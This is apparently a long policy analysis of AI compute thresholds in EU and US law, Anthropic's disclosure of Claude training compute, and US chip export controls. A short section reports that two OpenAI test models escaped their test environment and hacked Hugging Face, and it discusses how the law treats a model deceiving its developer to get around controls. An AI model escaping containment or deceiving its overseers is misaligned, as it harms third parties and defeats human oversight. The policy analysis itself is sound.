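Its main example is o1, which by its account OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o. By its estimate, the reasoning training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Yet accuracy rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond and from 50% to 95% on the hardest questions of MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Using the same compute to continue pretraining would have changed almost nothing. An operation of reasoning training can therefore add far more capability than an operation of pretraining, but the Act counts them equally.

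In 2025 the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, and Epoch AI expected it might soon exceed the compute used for pretraining. That would bring some of these models back above the threshold, because the Act counts both. But a developer that copied the method later, when it needed less compute, could still stay below the threshold.

Distillation raises a similar problem. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. A regulator that counts only the compute used to train the student leaves out most of the compute that its performance depends on. Reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, can also take a lot of compute that current rules don't clearly cover.

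Computation after training is a bigger difficulty for the threshold. A model can write a longer chain of reasoning, try a problem many times or use tools such as a web browser, none of which adds to its training compute. Ansari uses illustrative numbers to describe a capability that needs 10^26 training operations if the model answers in one pass, but only 10^24 if it compensates with more computation during use.

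### What a new number can fix

A revised threshold can address the complaint that 10^25 is out of date and catches too many models. Epoch AI accepts that it can also account for more efficient pretraining. For that, the Commission would first have to decide whether the threshold should track the leading models or a fixed level of capability, because a single number cannot track both. The Act already defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, so the sensible choice is to use the threshold to identify those models and to raise it regularly.

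Better rules are needed for counting the compute used in distillation and reward models. Raising or lowering the threshold would not help, because two models with the same official total could have used very different amounts of uncounted compute. Even perfect accounting would not solve the problem of reasoning training, because the capability gained per operation depends on the method and the base model.

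Regulators need to test what models can do to account for computation during use and to catch dangerous capabilities in models trained with little compute. The tests should give models the tools and computing time that a determined user would have. Counting users would also help regulators find models that pose a risk mainly because many people depend on them.

The Commission already has the legal power to act on such evidence by designating a model below the threshold. All providers of general-purpose models must also document their training compute and supply the figure on request. But a model below 10^25 operations does not trigger the presumption, so the Commission or its scientific panel has to notice the danger first, which takes evaluators and clear criteria. The internal note that made the compute threshold a priority for 2026 listed the criteria for systemic risk among the items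 to set aside, according to LexisNexis. It was unclear whether this meant the Commission would not adopt them that year.

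## The American threshold of 10^26 operations

American laws on the most advanced AI models mostly use a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the European Union's. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some of the most capable in the world, took fewer operations than that to train.

### From an executive order to state law

President Biden introduced this threshold in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. A company of any size that was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, its protection of the model's weights and the results of safety tests. The largest training run of that year, for Google's Gemini Ultra, used about half as many operations, so the requirement mainly applied to future models.

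The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. It also required owners of computing clusters to report any with a theoretical top speed above 10^20 operations a second, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days. The Commerce Department was supposed to replace these figures with its own and update them regularly, but it had not finished when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

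By then California's legislature had passed SB 1047 (2024), which would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models and smaller ones might be just as dangerous. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold but imposes much lighter duties.

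SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the National Law Review, it requires every "frontier developer" to publish a transparency report about its models and to report safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours in urgent cases. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the office summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

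A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Legislators first added a revenue test of $100 million to avoid overburdening small start-ups, according to a California State Assembly analysis. They later raised it to $500 million to satisfy the bill's opponents. The Assembly's analysis of the later version lists other concessions, including dropping independent audits and excluding all models below the compute threshold. The revenue test exempts young companies from the heaviest duties, but it also exempts a company that has raised billions of dollars for training and sells little.

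New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with a cost test instead, under which a model was covered only if its training compute cost more than $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to SB 53, including the $500 million revenue test. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

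| Measure | Status | Added test | Main duties above 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | In force October 2023 to January 2025 | None | Report training plans, security and test results to the federal government |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Training cost above $100 million | Safety plans, the ability to shut a model down, audits |
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Publish a risk framework and transparency reports, report incidents |
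| RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 | Revenue above $500 million | Publish safety protocols, report incidents within 72 hours |

None of the laws in force bans a model for exceeding the threshold. If a capable model falls below it, the state mainly loses a published account of the model's risks and a report if something goes wrong.

### Which operations count

SB 53 counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by switching number formats. The count is also cumulative, as the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) points out. It includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later continues training with another 3 × 10^25, the total of 1.1 × 10^26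 exceeds the threshold.

This settles how to treat the reasoning training that produced o1 and R1, but it leaves out other work that can make a model more capable. SB 53 does not mention the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which the EU counts, or the compute used to train a teacher model for distillation. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 did cover any model distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation itself cost more than $5 million in compute. At the prices in the DeepSeek section, all four low-cost reasoning projects fell far below that threshold.

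SB 53 counts a company as a frontier developer only if it uses, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations itself. A start-up that fine-tunes someone else's large model is not covered, no matter how capable the resulting model is.

### Who can change the number

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have had the state's Government Operations Agency set the thresholds from 2027, including those for models made by fine-tuning. An early version of SB 53 similarly allowed the state's Attorney General to adjust the definitions, but the legislature removed that power before passing the bill.

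Only an annual review remains. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The aim is to keep them focused on models and companies at the frontier of AI development. The department must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and it should prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a developer know before training whether it will be covered.

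Those preferences support keeping a compute threshold, but the department can only recommend a new number. The legislature must pass another law to adopt it, whereas the European Commission can amend the EU's threshold through secondary legislation.

In November 2026, after a separate review, Newsom's administration recommended mandatory state standards for all AI companies, independent testing during and after training, and power to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. It also wants the state to be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. None of the recommendations summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets a new compute threshold. Standards for all AI companies could make the 10^26 threshold less important, though a legislature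 would still have to decide which models need the most expensive tests. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the year's new Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that some of these models had advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, posted the same figure and added that many of the models had used far less. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that McCandlish acknowledged that publishing such numbers would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage but thought the matter too important to keep quiet.

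*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post citing a clarification by McCandlish, reports that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. That makes it roughly comparable to the count in SB 53. If it had covered only pretraining, some of the models might still have been above the threshold.

Anthropic did not say which models it meant. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the compute of leading models, replied to backslashN that the statement could be true even if the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations. He thinks Opus 5.5 probably did too, and that the models below the threshold include Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0.

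Nesov previously guessed that Anthropic used 3 × 10^26 operations for the first training of its Opus 4 models, assuming the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips and an 8-bit number format. He now guesses that the company used the equivalent of 25,000 chips and a 16-bit format, in which an H100 performs half as many operations per second. Together these changes cut the estimate to about 7.5 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. Even an outsider with a reasonable idea of the developer's hardware can easily put a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

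Which models fell below the threshold matters a lot. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Opus 5.5 scores 177.4, Fable 5.2 scores 179.4, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4. These scores come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's essay, which notes that Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's only as the public can use them. If Nesov is wrong about Opus 5.5, the threshold already does not cover a model about as capable as OpenAI's best public one. If he is right, the models it does not cover were at the frontier earlier in 2026 and have since fallen behind.

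Even in the second case, the problem differs from the EU's, where the main worry was that followers would match an old capability with less compute. Anthropic is a leader, and it apparently advanced the frontier without crossing the threshold. The margin for those models' capabilities against a threshold of 10^26 was below one from the start.

Anthropic probably remains a large frontier developer under SB 53, and so must keep publishing its framework, because "most" implies that at least one model exceeded 10^26 operations, which is enough to qualify. But SB 53 requires transparency reports only for frontier models, so Anthropic could legally release models below the threshold without them. The same gap affects models that Anthropic uses only internally. 机器之心 reports that the company has three unreleased models, the newest of which scores 186.3, almost seven points above Fable 5.2. Kaplan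 confirmed that the company uses its strongest model internally. McCandlish's figure covers only released models, so it can't be used to determine whether SB 53 requires the company to report on the risks from these three.

Kaplan expects the gap to widen. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any one training run, even if it did not limit the pace of its research. It would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, but much of that would not count towards any single model's total. A threshold would then measure a shrinking part of what makes a leading developer's models good.

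McCandlish concludes that regulators should also look at what models can do and how much AI speeds up AI research. Kaplan similarly argues against relying on pretraining loss alone, the measure that OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed.

### What the Hugging Face incident shows about the threshold

In July 2026 two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), citing Politico, reports that OpenAI disclosed this voluntarily and that SB 53 did not require it to. McCandlish is therefore right that the incident fell outside the law. He blames the law's reliance on a threshold of 10^26 operations.

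That explanation is much less certain. He says Anthropic doesn't know how much compute other developers use, and OpenAI's request to amend SB 53 suggests other gaps. OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and wants developers to monitor them for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

The law's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can count without injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and clearly increases catastrophic risk. A break-in that exposed data and hurt nobody might not qualify even if both models had used 10^27 operations.

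Lowering the threshold to 10^25 might therefore not have made OpenAI report the hack. California would also have had to change which incidents count and at what stage of development. The incident is a good reason to amend SB 53, but it provides little evidence about where the threshold should be.

### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. McCandlish says this would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more capable models between the two thresholds.

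This makes the proposal more credible than if it mainly burdened rivals. Still, Anthropic already publishes safety documents for its models and has the staff and revenue to comply, so a lower threshold would cost it less than it would cost a competitor starting from nothing. Anthropic also gains from a reputation for safety and efficiency, and its disclosure helps with both.

In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it persuaded a federal court that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The bill would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident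 reporting.

SB 53 covers those subjects. If Congress passed such a bill, whatever definition it contained would replace California's for these purposes, and California's annual review could no longer correct the definition. Safety advocates objected that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress, because it would not require evaluators to be licensed and would make it harder for the government to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws.

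In June a frontier developer also proposed writing the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then overriding state laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). A federal law could give companies a single set of rules, but if it set a fixed compute threshold, only Congress could change that threshold.

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, opposes a threshold of 10^25. On 30 November he argued that it would cover small companies and independent developers, who are less able to absorb the cost, and so would favour the established laboratories. He also said it was about a hundredth of the 10^27 operations associated with leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in AI start-ups have an obvious interest in keeping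 those companies exempt from the rules.

Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakened the second argument. The models it described used less than ten times the compute of the proposed threshold. Some leading models may well have used 10^27 operations, but a law that covered only those would miss some of their competitors.

The first argument depends on how legislators write the change. Pretraining with 10^25 operations would cost about $16 million at the efficiency and prices DeepSeek reported, and SB 53's definition excludes companies that only fine-tune other people's models. Anthropic's proposal also concerns large developers. If California kept the $500 million revenue test and lowered the threshold only for companies above it, few start-ups would be affected. If it lowered the threshold for everyone, a start-up with one $16 million training run would have to publish transparency reports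 and report incidents. Those duties are fairly light, but the number of affected companies would grow each year as training got cheaper.

OpenAI's request in August would leave the threshold of 10^26 operations unchanged. It would extend SB 53 to more stages of a model's life and require stronger cybersecurity throughout. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before it passed, and after the hack it had reason to show that it accepted regulation. Its proposed definition of a serious incident closely matches the incident that had just embarrassed it, so a different kind of failure might again go unreported.

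The two proposals address different gaps, and California could adopt both. But OpenAI's would be hard to apply with a high threshold, because a model partway through training may not yet have used 10^26 operations, and under Anthropic's figures it may never use that many. The law could still miss a dangerous model during testing unless it went by the developer's plans or covered all of a large developer's models.

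Researchers convened by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, treat the choice of which companies to cover as one of several decisions that will shape how SB 53 works. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, November 2026) recommends that California build its capacity to evaluate models, collect enough information on serious incidents and prepare for recursive self-improvement. The researchers' general approach, first set out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), is to let companies design their own safety practices while the state checks what they report.

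That approach would also help with the compute threshold, since outsiders have been wrong about Claude's training compute and only Anthropic could correct them. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar now works at Anthropic, project adviser Dean Ball at OpenAI, and Michael Chen at the state office that receives incident reports under SB 53. They did the work before moving, and its emphasis on checking companies' claims doesn't obviously favour either company.

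### How long a threshold of 10^25 would last

Suppose a dangerous capability now takes 10^26 operations to reach. This figure is illustrative, because nobody has published the compute needed for any particular dangerous capability. A threshold of 10^25 would then have a tenfold margin.

As calculated earlier, such a margin lasts about 2.2 years at 2.8-fold a year, the slowest published rate for language models. It lasts about seven months at the fastest, the 57-fold weighted mean from *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. Counting from December 2026, the threshold would stop covering new models with this capability between the summer of 2027 and early 2029. At the sixfold rate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), that would happen in about March 2028.

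The next table varies the starting figure. The highest, 3 × 10^26, is the amount Nesov uses as an example for Anthropic's Fable 5.

| Operations needed now | Threshold | Useful life at 2.8-fold a year | At 6-fold | At 57-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 19 months | 11 months | 5 months |
| 10^26 | 10^25 | 27 months | 15 months | 7 months |
| 3 × 10^26 | 10^25 | 40 months | 23 months | 10 months |
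| 3 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 13 months | 7 months | 3 months |

Lowering the threshold tenfold adds the same amount of time regardless of the starting figure, as long as the compute needed for a capability falls at a constant rate. For the capability that needs 3 × 10^26 operations, it adds 27 months at the slowest rate and 7 months at the fastest.

Legislating takes up part of that time. The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due in January 2027. On the fastest ordinary timetable, legislators might pass a new threshold that September and bring it into force in January 2028. By then, a capability that took 10^26 operations in December 2026 would need about 3.3 × 10^25 at the slowest rate, 1.5 × 10^25 at the sixfold rate and 1.3 × 10^24 at the fastest. The new threshold would cover that capability for less than three months at the sixfold rate and not at all at the fastest.

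California could gain time by passing an urgent law, as Becerra's promise suggests it might, or by giving an agency the power to change the number. It could also require large developers to report on every model that reaches a set level in capability tests, however much compute the model took. Revenue already identifies the large developers that should run these tests, so the law would not need a compute threshold to find them. Compute would still help to spot a new developer that spends heavily on training before it has much revenue.

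## Export controls on AI chips

American export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can get, whatever they plan to train on them, whereas the compute thresholds in European and American law count the operations in a training run.

### The rules since October 2022

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it added the H800, the chip on which DeepSeek trained V3, to the restrictions. In January 2025 BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* extended the licensing system worldwide and added a control on the weights of some advanced closed models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework.

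BIS then loosened the rules for China with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026). Officials now review applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips case by case, instead of presuming that they will refuse. The seller must show that the sale won't delay orders from American customers, and it may ship to China no more than half as much of a product as it ships within the United States. Officials still presume that they will refuse applications to sell faster chips.

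Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips they were not allowed to buy. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power remotely was not an export. The current rule, in force since 19 November, narrows that exception. BIS (2026) wants to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on physical shipments.

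According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for chips they know will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is American. The rule formally repeals most of the 2025 framework, including its control on model weights.

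"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 16,000, so the limit is about 750 chips. Judging by the GPU-hours DeepSeek reported, that many chips could repeat V3's training run in about five months. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, the same chips could train a model as capable as V3 in less than a week using methods two years newer. A fixed limit on rented chips therefore becomes less restrictive over time, as does a fixed threshold in operations.

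China also restricts imports of the chips. In August, James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reported that most of the H200s each approved company could buy had to stay outside the mainland. In November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in a quarter. It gave no reason, but AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that about 600,000 H200s were already waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Those chips have roughly a third of the computing power that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

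### Denial and lead

People who argue about whether the controls work often have different aims in mind. One is denial, which means preventing China from ever having a particular capability, such as a model that can break into well-defended computer networks. Another is to preserve the lead of American models over China's.

The January 2026 rule is mainly meant to preserve the American lead over China. BIS wrote that its conditions should ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". The cap on shipments to China is also relative. It is set at half of shipments to American customers, so China can buy more chips when American customers do.

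Export controls on chips can't permanently deny a follower a given AI capability, because the compute needed for that capability keeps falling. Suppose a leader has 100,000 chips and a follower has 10,000 of the same kind. The leader uses all its chips for three months to train a model with capability X. The follower can't do the same in that time. Neither gets more chips, but both benefit from methods that cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold a year. After about 15 months, the follower can train a model with X in three months on its 10,000 chips. By then, the leader can train a model that would have needed a million chips with the old methods. The follower is still behind by a factor of ten in effective compute, but it has the capability that the controls were supposed to deny it.

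The formula for a control's useful life also gives this lag. Here the margin is the gap in compute between the two sides, and g is the yearly growth of the follower's effective compute (its chips multiplied by the efficiency of its methods). The next table adds growth in the number or speed of chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, so the table uses that rate for the leader. The table also assumes a tenfold gap at the start and a sixfold yearly gain in the efficiency of methods.

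| Leader's yearly compute growth | Follower's yearly compute growth | Lag for today's best model | Lag for the best model a year from now | Lag for the best model two years from now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 15 months | 15 months | 15 months |
| 4-fold | 4-fold | 9 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| 4-fold | 2-fold | 11 months | 14 months | 18 months |

When both sides add chips at the same rate, the lag is shorter than when neither adds any, even though the gap in compute stays tenfold. A short lag therefore does not prove that the controls have failed to limit China's chips. The lag grows only if the controls make China's compute grow more slowly than America's.

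A lead is most useful against dangers that depend on relative performance, such as a contest between two militaries. If a capability is dangerous in itself, a lead only gives the leader time to prepare.

### How laboratories with less compute catch up

The example assumes that both sides benefit equally from better methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether a company with a tenth of a leader's compute could gain more from better methods than the leader does. A gap of this size existed in 2025, when Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

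A company short of chips could try to invent better methods before its richer rivals do. A shortage of chips encourages researchers to try risky ideas that might save a lot of compute, and DeepSeek came up with several good ones, including GRPO. But researchers need a lot of compute to test whether an idea works in large models, and leading companies can pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Google and OpenAI, which both have a lot of compute, developed the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models.

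Copying a method is easier than inventing it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But even a company that learned a rival's methods on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with them, while the rival kept improving. Leading companies also copy methods from the companies behind them. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that copying replaces only part of their research.

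Distillation helps followers most. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, it cut the pretraining compute needed for the same performance several-fold on GPQA Diamond's science questions and by far more on competition mathematics. Across a wider set of tests, Epoch AI's best evidence is Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Olmo 3's developers also used other methods, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving.

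Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation narrows a tenfold gap several times over but does not close it. If distillation narrowed the gap to threefold, the lag in the table's middle row would fall from nine months to four. Limits on chips do little to prevent distillation. But distillation can't put a follower ahead, because it depends on an existing stronger model, and a leader can keep its best model private.

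The evidence for this conclusion is limited, as Epoch AI admits, and includes a possible counterexample. By its estimates, R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations and o1 very roughly ten times as many, yet R1 matched o1 in mathematics four months after o1's announcement. Reasoning was a new method with unusually large gains, so catching up this quickly may be rare. Epoch AI expects China to have trouble narrowing the gap over the next two or three years because of the export controls and the difficulty of expanding its own chip production. It is much less sure about later years.

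### How much compute new methods need

Export controls might also slow China's progress by leaving its researchers too few chips to discover better methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this idea by cataloguing 36 pretraining innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used. For each one, he used the original publication to estimate the total operations in the experiments and the combined speed of the chips that ran them.

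Most of the innovations needed very little compute by current standards. The experiments behind the transformer ran on a single machine with eight chips and took about 4 × 10^19 operations, less than a 50,000th of V3's training run. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. One of these was ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's training over many chips, although testing it required hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

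Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under each of two strict compute limits. About half needed no more operations than GPT-2's training, and about half needed no more than eight H100s. He concluded that export controls were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, which probably already had enough chips for it.

The requirements are rising, however. Among innovations that used more than a negligible number of operations, the number of operations grew 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the speed of the hardware grew 2.1-fold (1.4 to 2.8). If this continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 operations. DeepSeek already had twice as many chips of similar speed in 2024, and it used three times as many operations to train V3. On these figures, a shortage of chips would not prevent a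 company of DeepSeek's size from making a typical discovery in 2028.

These figures probably underestimate the compute that research needs. They leave out failed experiments, most of the later work to check that a method still helps in large models, and everything that closed companies such as OpenAI keep secret. They also leave out post-training, where much of the recent progress has happened. These omissions explain most of the apparent conflict with Epoch AI's view that compute is a major advantage in research. A small cluster may be enough for one good idea, but a company with ten times the compute can test many more ideas and find out sooner which ones work in large models. Chip controls therefore probably slow Chinese research somewhat without coming close to stopping it.

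Some critics argue that the controls speed up research into efficiency. Barnett considers it plausible that strict limits on compute would push researchers towards methods that need less of it. Such methods would make it harder to deny China a capability, but their effect on the American lead depends on who else can use them. Epoch AI expects the main innovations in DeepSeek's V3 to improve even the largest models, and DeepSeek published them, so American companies could use them with far more chips. China would gain on its rivals only from methods that it kept secret or that helped small training runs more than large ones.

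### Anthropic's forecast and its critics

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, makes a detailed case for tighter controls. It estimates that the best American models were then at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Anthropic thought a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 might be possible if the government acted quickly.

Anthropic attributes the small size of the existing lead to the talent of Chinese researchers, distillation, and the use of smuggling and data centres abroad to get around the chip controls. Federal prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The *Financial Times* had reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia, which was legal before the November rule.

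China's own chips can't yet fill the gap. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, gives the same figures in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The figures are based on Huawei doubling its production from two million chips in 2026 to four million in 2027. Its output still halves relative to Nvidia's because Nvidia's grows even faster.

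Epoch AI also puts Huawei below 4% in 2026, and expects about 1% through 2028 if Huawei can use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, however, calculates that SMIC, China's main contract chipmaker, could make tens of millions of Huawei's processors a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. The estimates are compatible because a processor without enough memory is of little use for AI. Together, they suggest that controls on memory and the equipment to make it may now matter more than controls on finished processors.

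Forkast reports a projection by Bernstein Research that Chinese companies' share of their home market for AI chips will rise from 17% in 2023 to 55% in 2027. That rise would not by itself show that the controls are failing, because a Chinese supplier can win most of a market that has few foreign chips and still produce far less computing power than Nvidia. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, said that China was "right behind us" while he was lobbying for permission to sell there. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, the top Chinese developers still rely mainly on Nvidia's chips.

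The more serious objection concerns the long run. *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, from the think tank CSIS, describes the view that very strict controls encourage other countries to develop technologies that may eventually surpass America's. On this view, the United States should sell its chips widely and make them the world standard. Anthropic replies that China began its main chip-industry programmes years before the controls. Beijing's limits on H200 imports support that reply, since they show that China will pursue independence even when Washington offers to sell. But Beijing may be so determined partly because Washington has cut off supplies before. Neither side of the debate can show how fast Huawei would have grown without the controls.

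*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the newsletter ChinAI, accuses Anthropic of ignoring evidence against its beliefs. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, questions the company's motives. Anthropic does compete with Chinese developers and would gain from controls that held them back. The complaint about evidence is also partly fair. Anthropic would credit the controls for a large American lead and blames loopholes for a small one, so it is hard to see what result would count against the controls. The November rule narrows one of those loopholes, and China's lag over the next two years should be a fairer test of whether the controls work.

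Anthropic's target of a 12-to-24-month lead also looks optimistic at the upper end. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If that ratio stayed constant and the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year, China would lag by 16 months even if it added no chips, and by less if it added some or continued to distil American models. A two-year lead would require the gap in chips to keep widening, or American companies to keep most of their new methods secret.

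### Chips for running models

A country also needs chips to run a model once it has one. Better training methods can let a follower use its 10,000 chips to build the same model as the leader, but the follower still has only a tenth of the leader's hardware to run it on.

Suppose the leader has 100,000 chips, the follower has 10,000, and each chip can run ten copies of the model. The leader can then run a million copies at once and the follower 100,000. If a new method doubles the number of copies per chip, the totals become two million and 200,000. Running models gets cheaper, so more people can afford to use them, but the leader can still run ten times as many copies as the follower if both have the same methods.

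This difference matters most for work that benefits from running many copies of a model, such as writing software, searching computer networks for flaws or serving millions of customers. It could matter even more for AI research. Epoch AI and Anthropic both expect leading companies to use their models increasingly to improve the next ones. A company with more chips could run more copies for this research, and its methods might then improve faster than its rivals'. The two sides in the earlier example would no longer share the same sixfold gain, and the lag would grow even if the ratio of chips stayed the same. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the gains so far from using AI in this research might be noticeable but were not yet decisive.

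The price of renting a GPU for an hour also rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, probably because Anthropic and OpenAI were buying so much computing power. A Chinese company that wants to run its models abroad therefore has to outbid them and comply with the November rule.

Export controls do much less to stop someone who needs to run only a few copies of a model. Planning a single attack may take one machine a few days, and no realistic chip control would stop a state from doing that. The controls also do not limit how widely people outside China use Chinese models, because when a Chinese developer releases a model's weights, companies in other countries can run it on their own Nvidia chips.

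## Claude Mythos and the lag of open-weight models

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not offer to the public because it was too good at breaking into software. Seven months later anyone could download a Chinese model that attacked simulated computer networks about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June.

### Who could use Mythos

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the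 machine.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic expected others to have a comparable model soon and wanted these organisations to find and fix flaws in their own systems first. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project.

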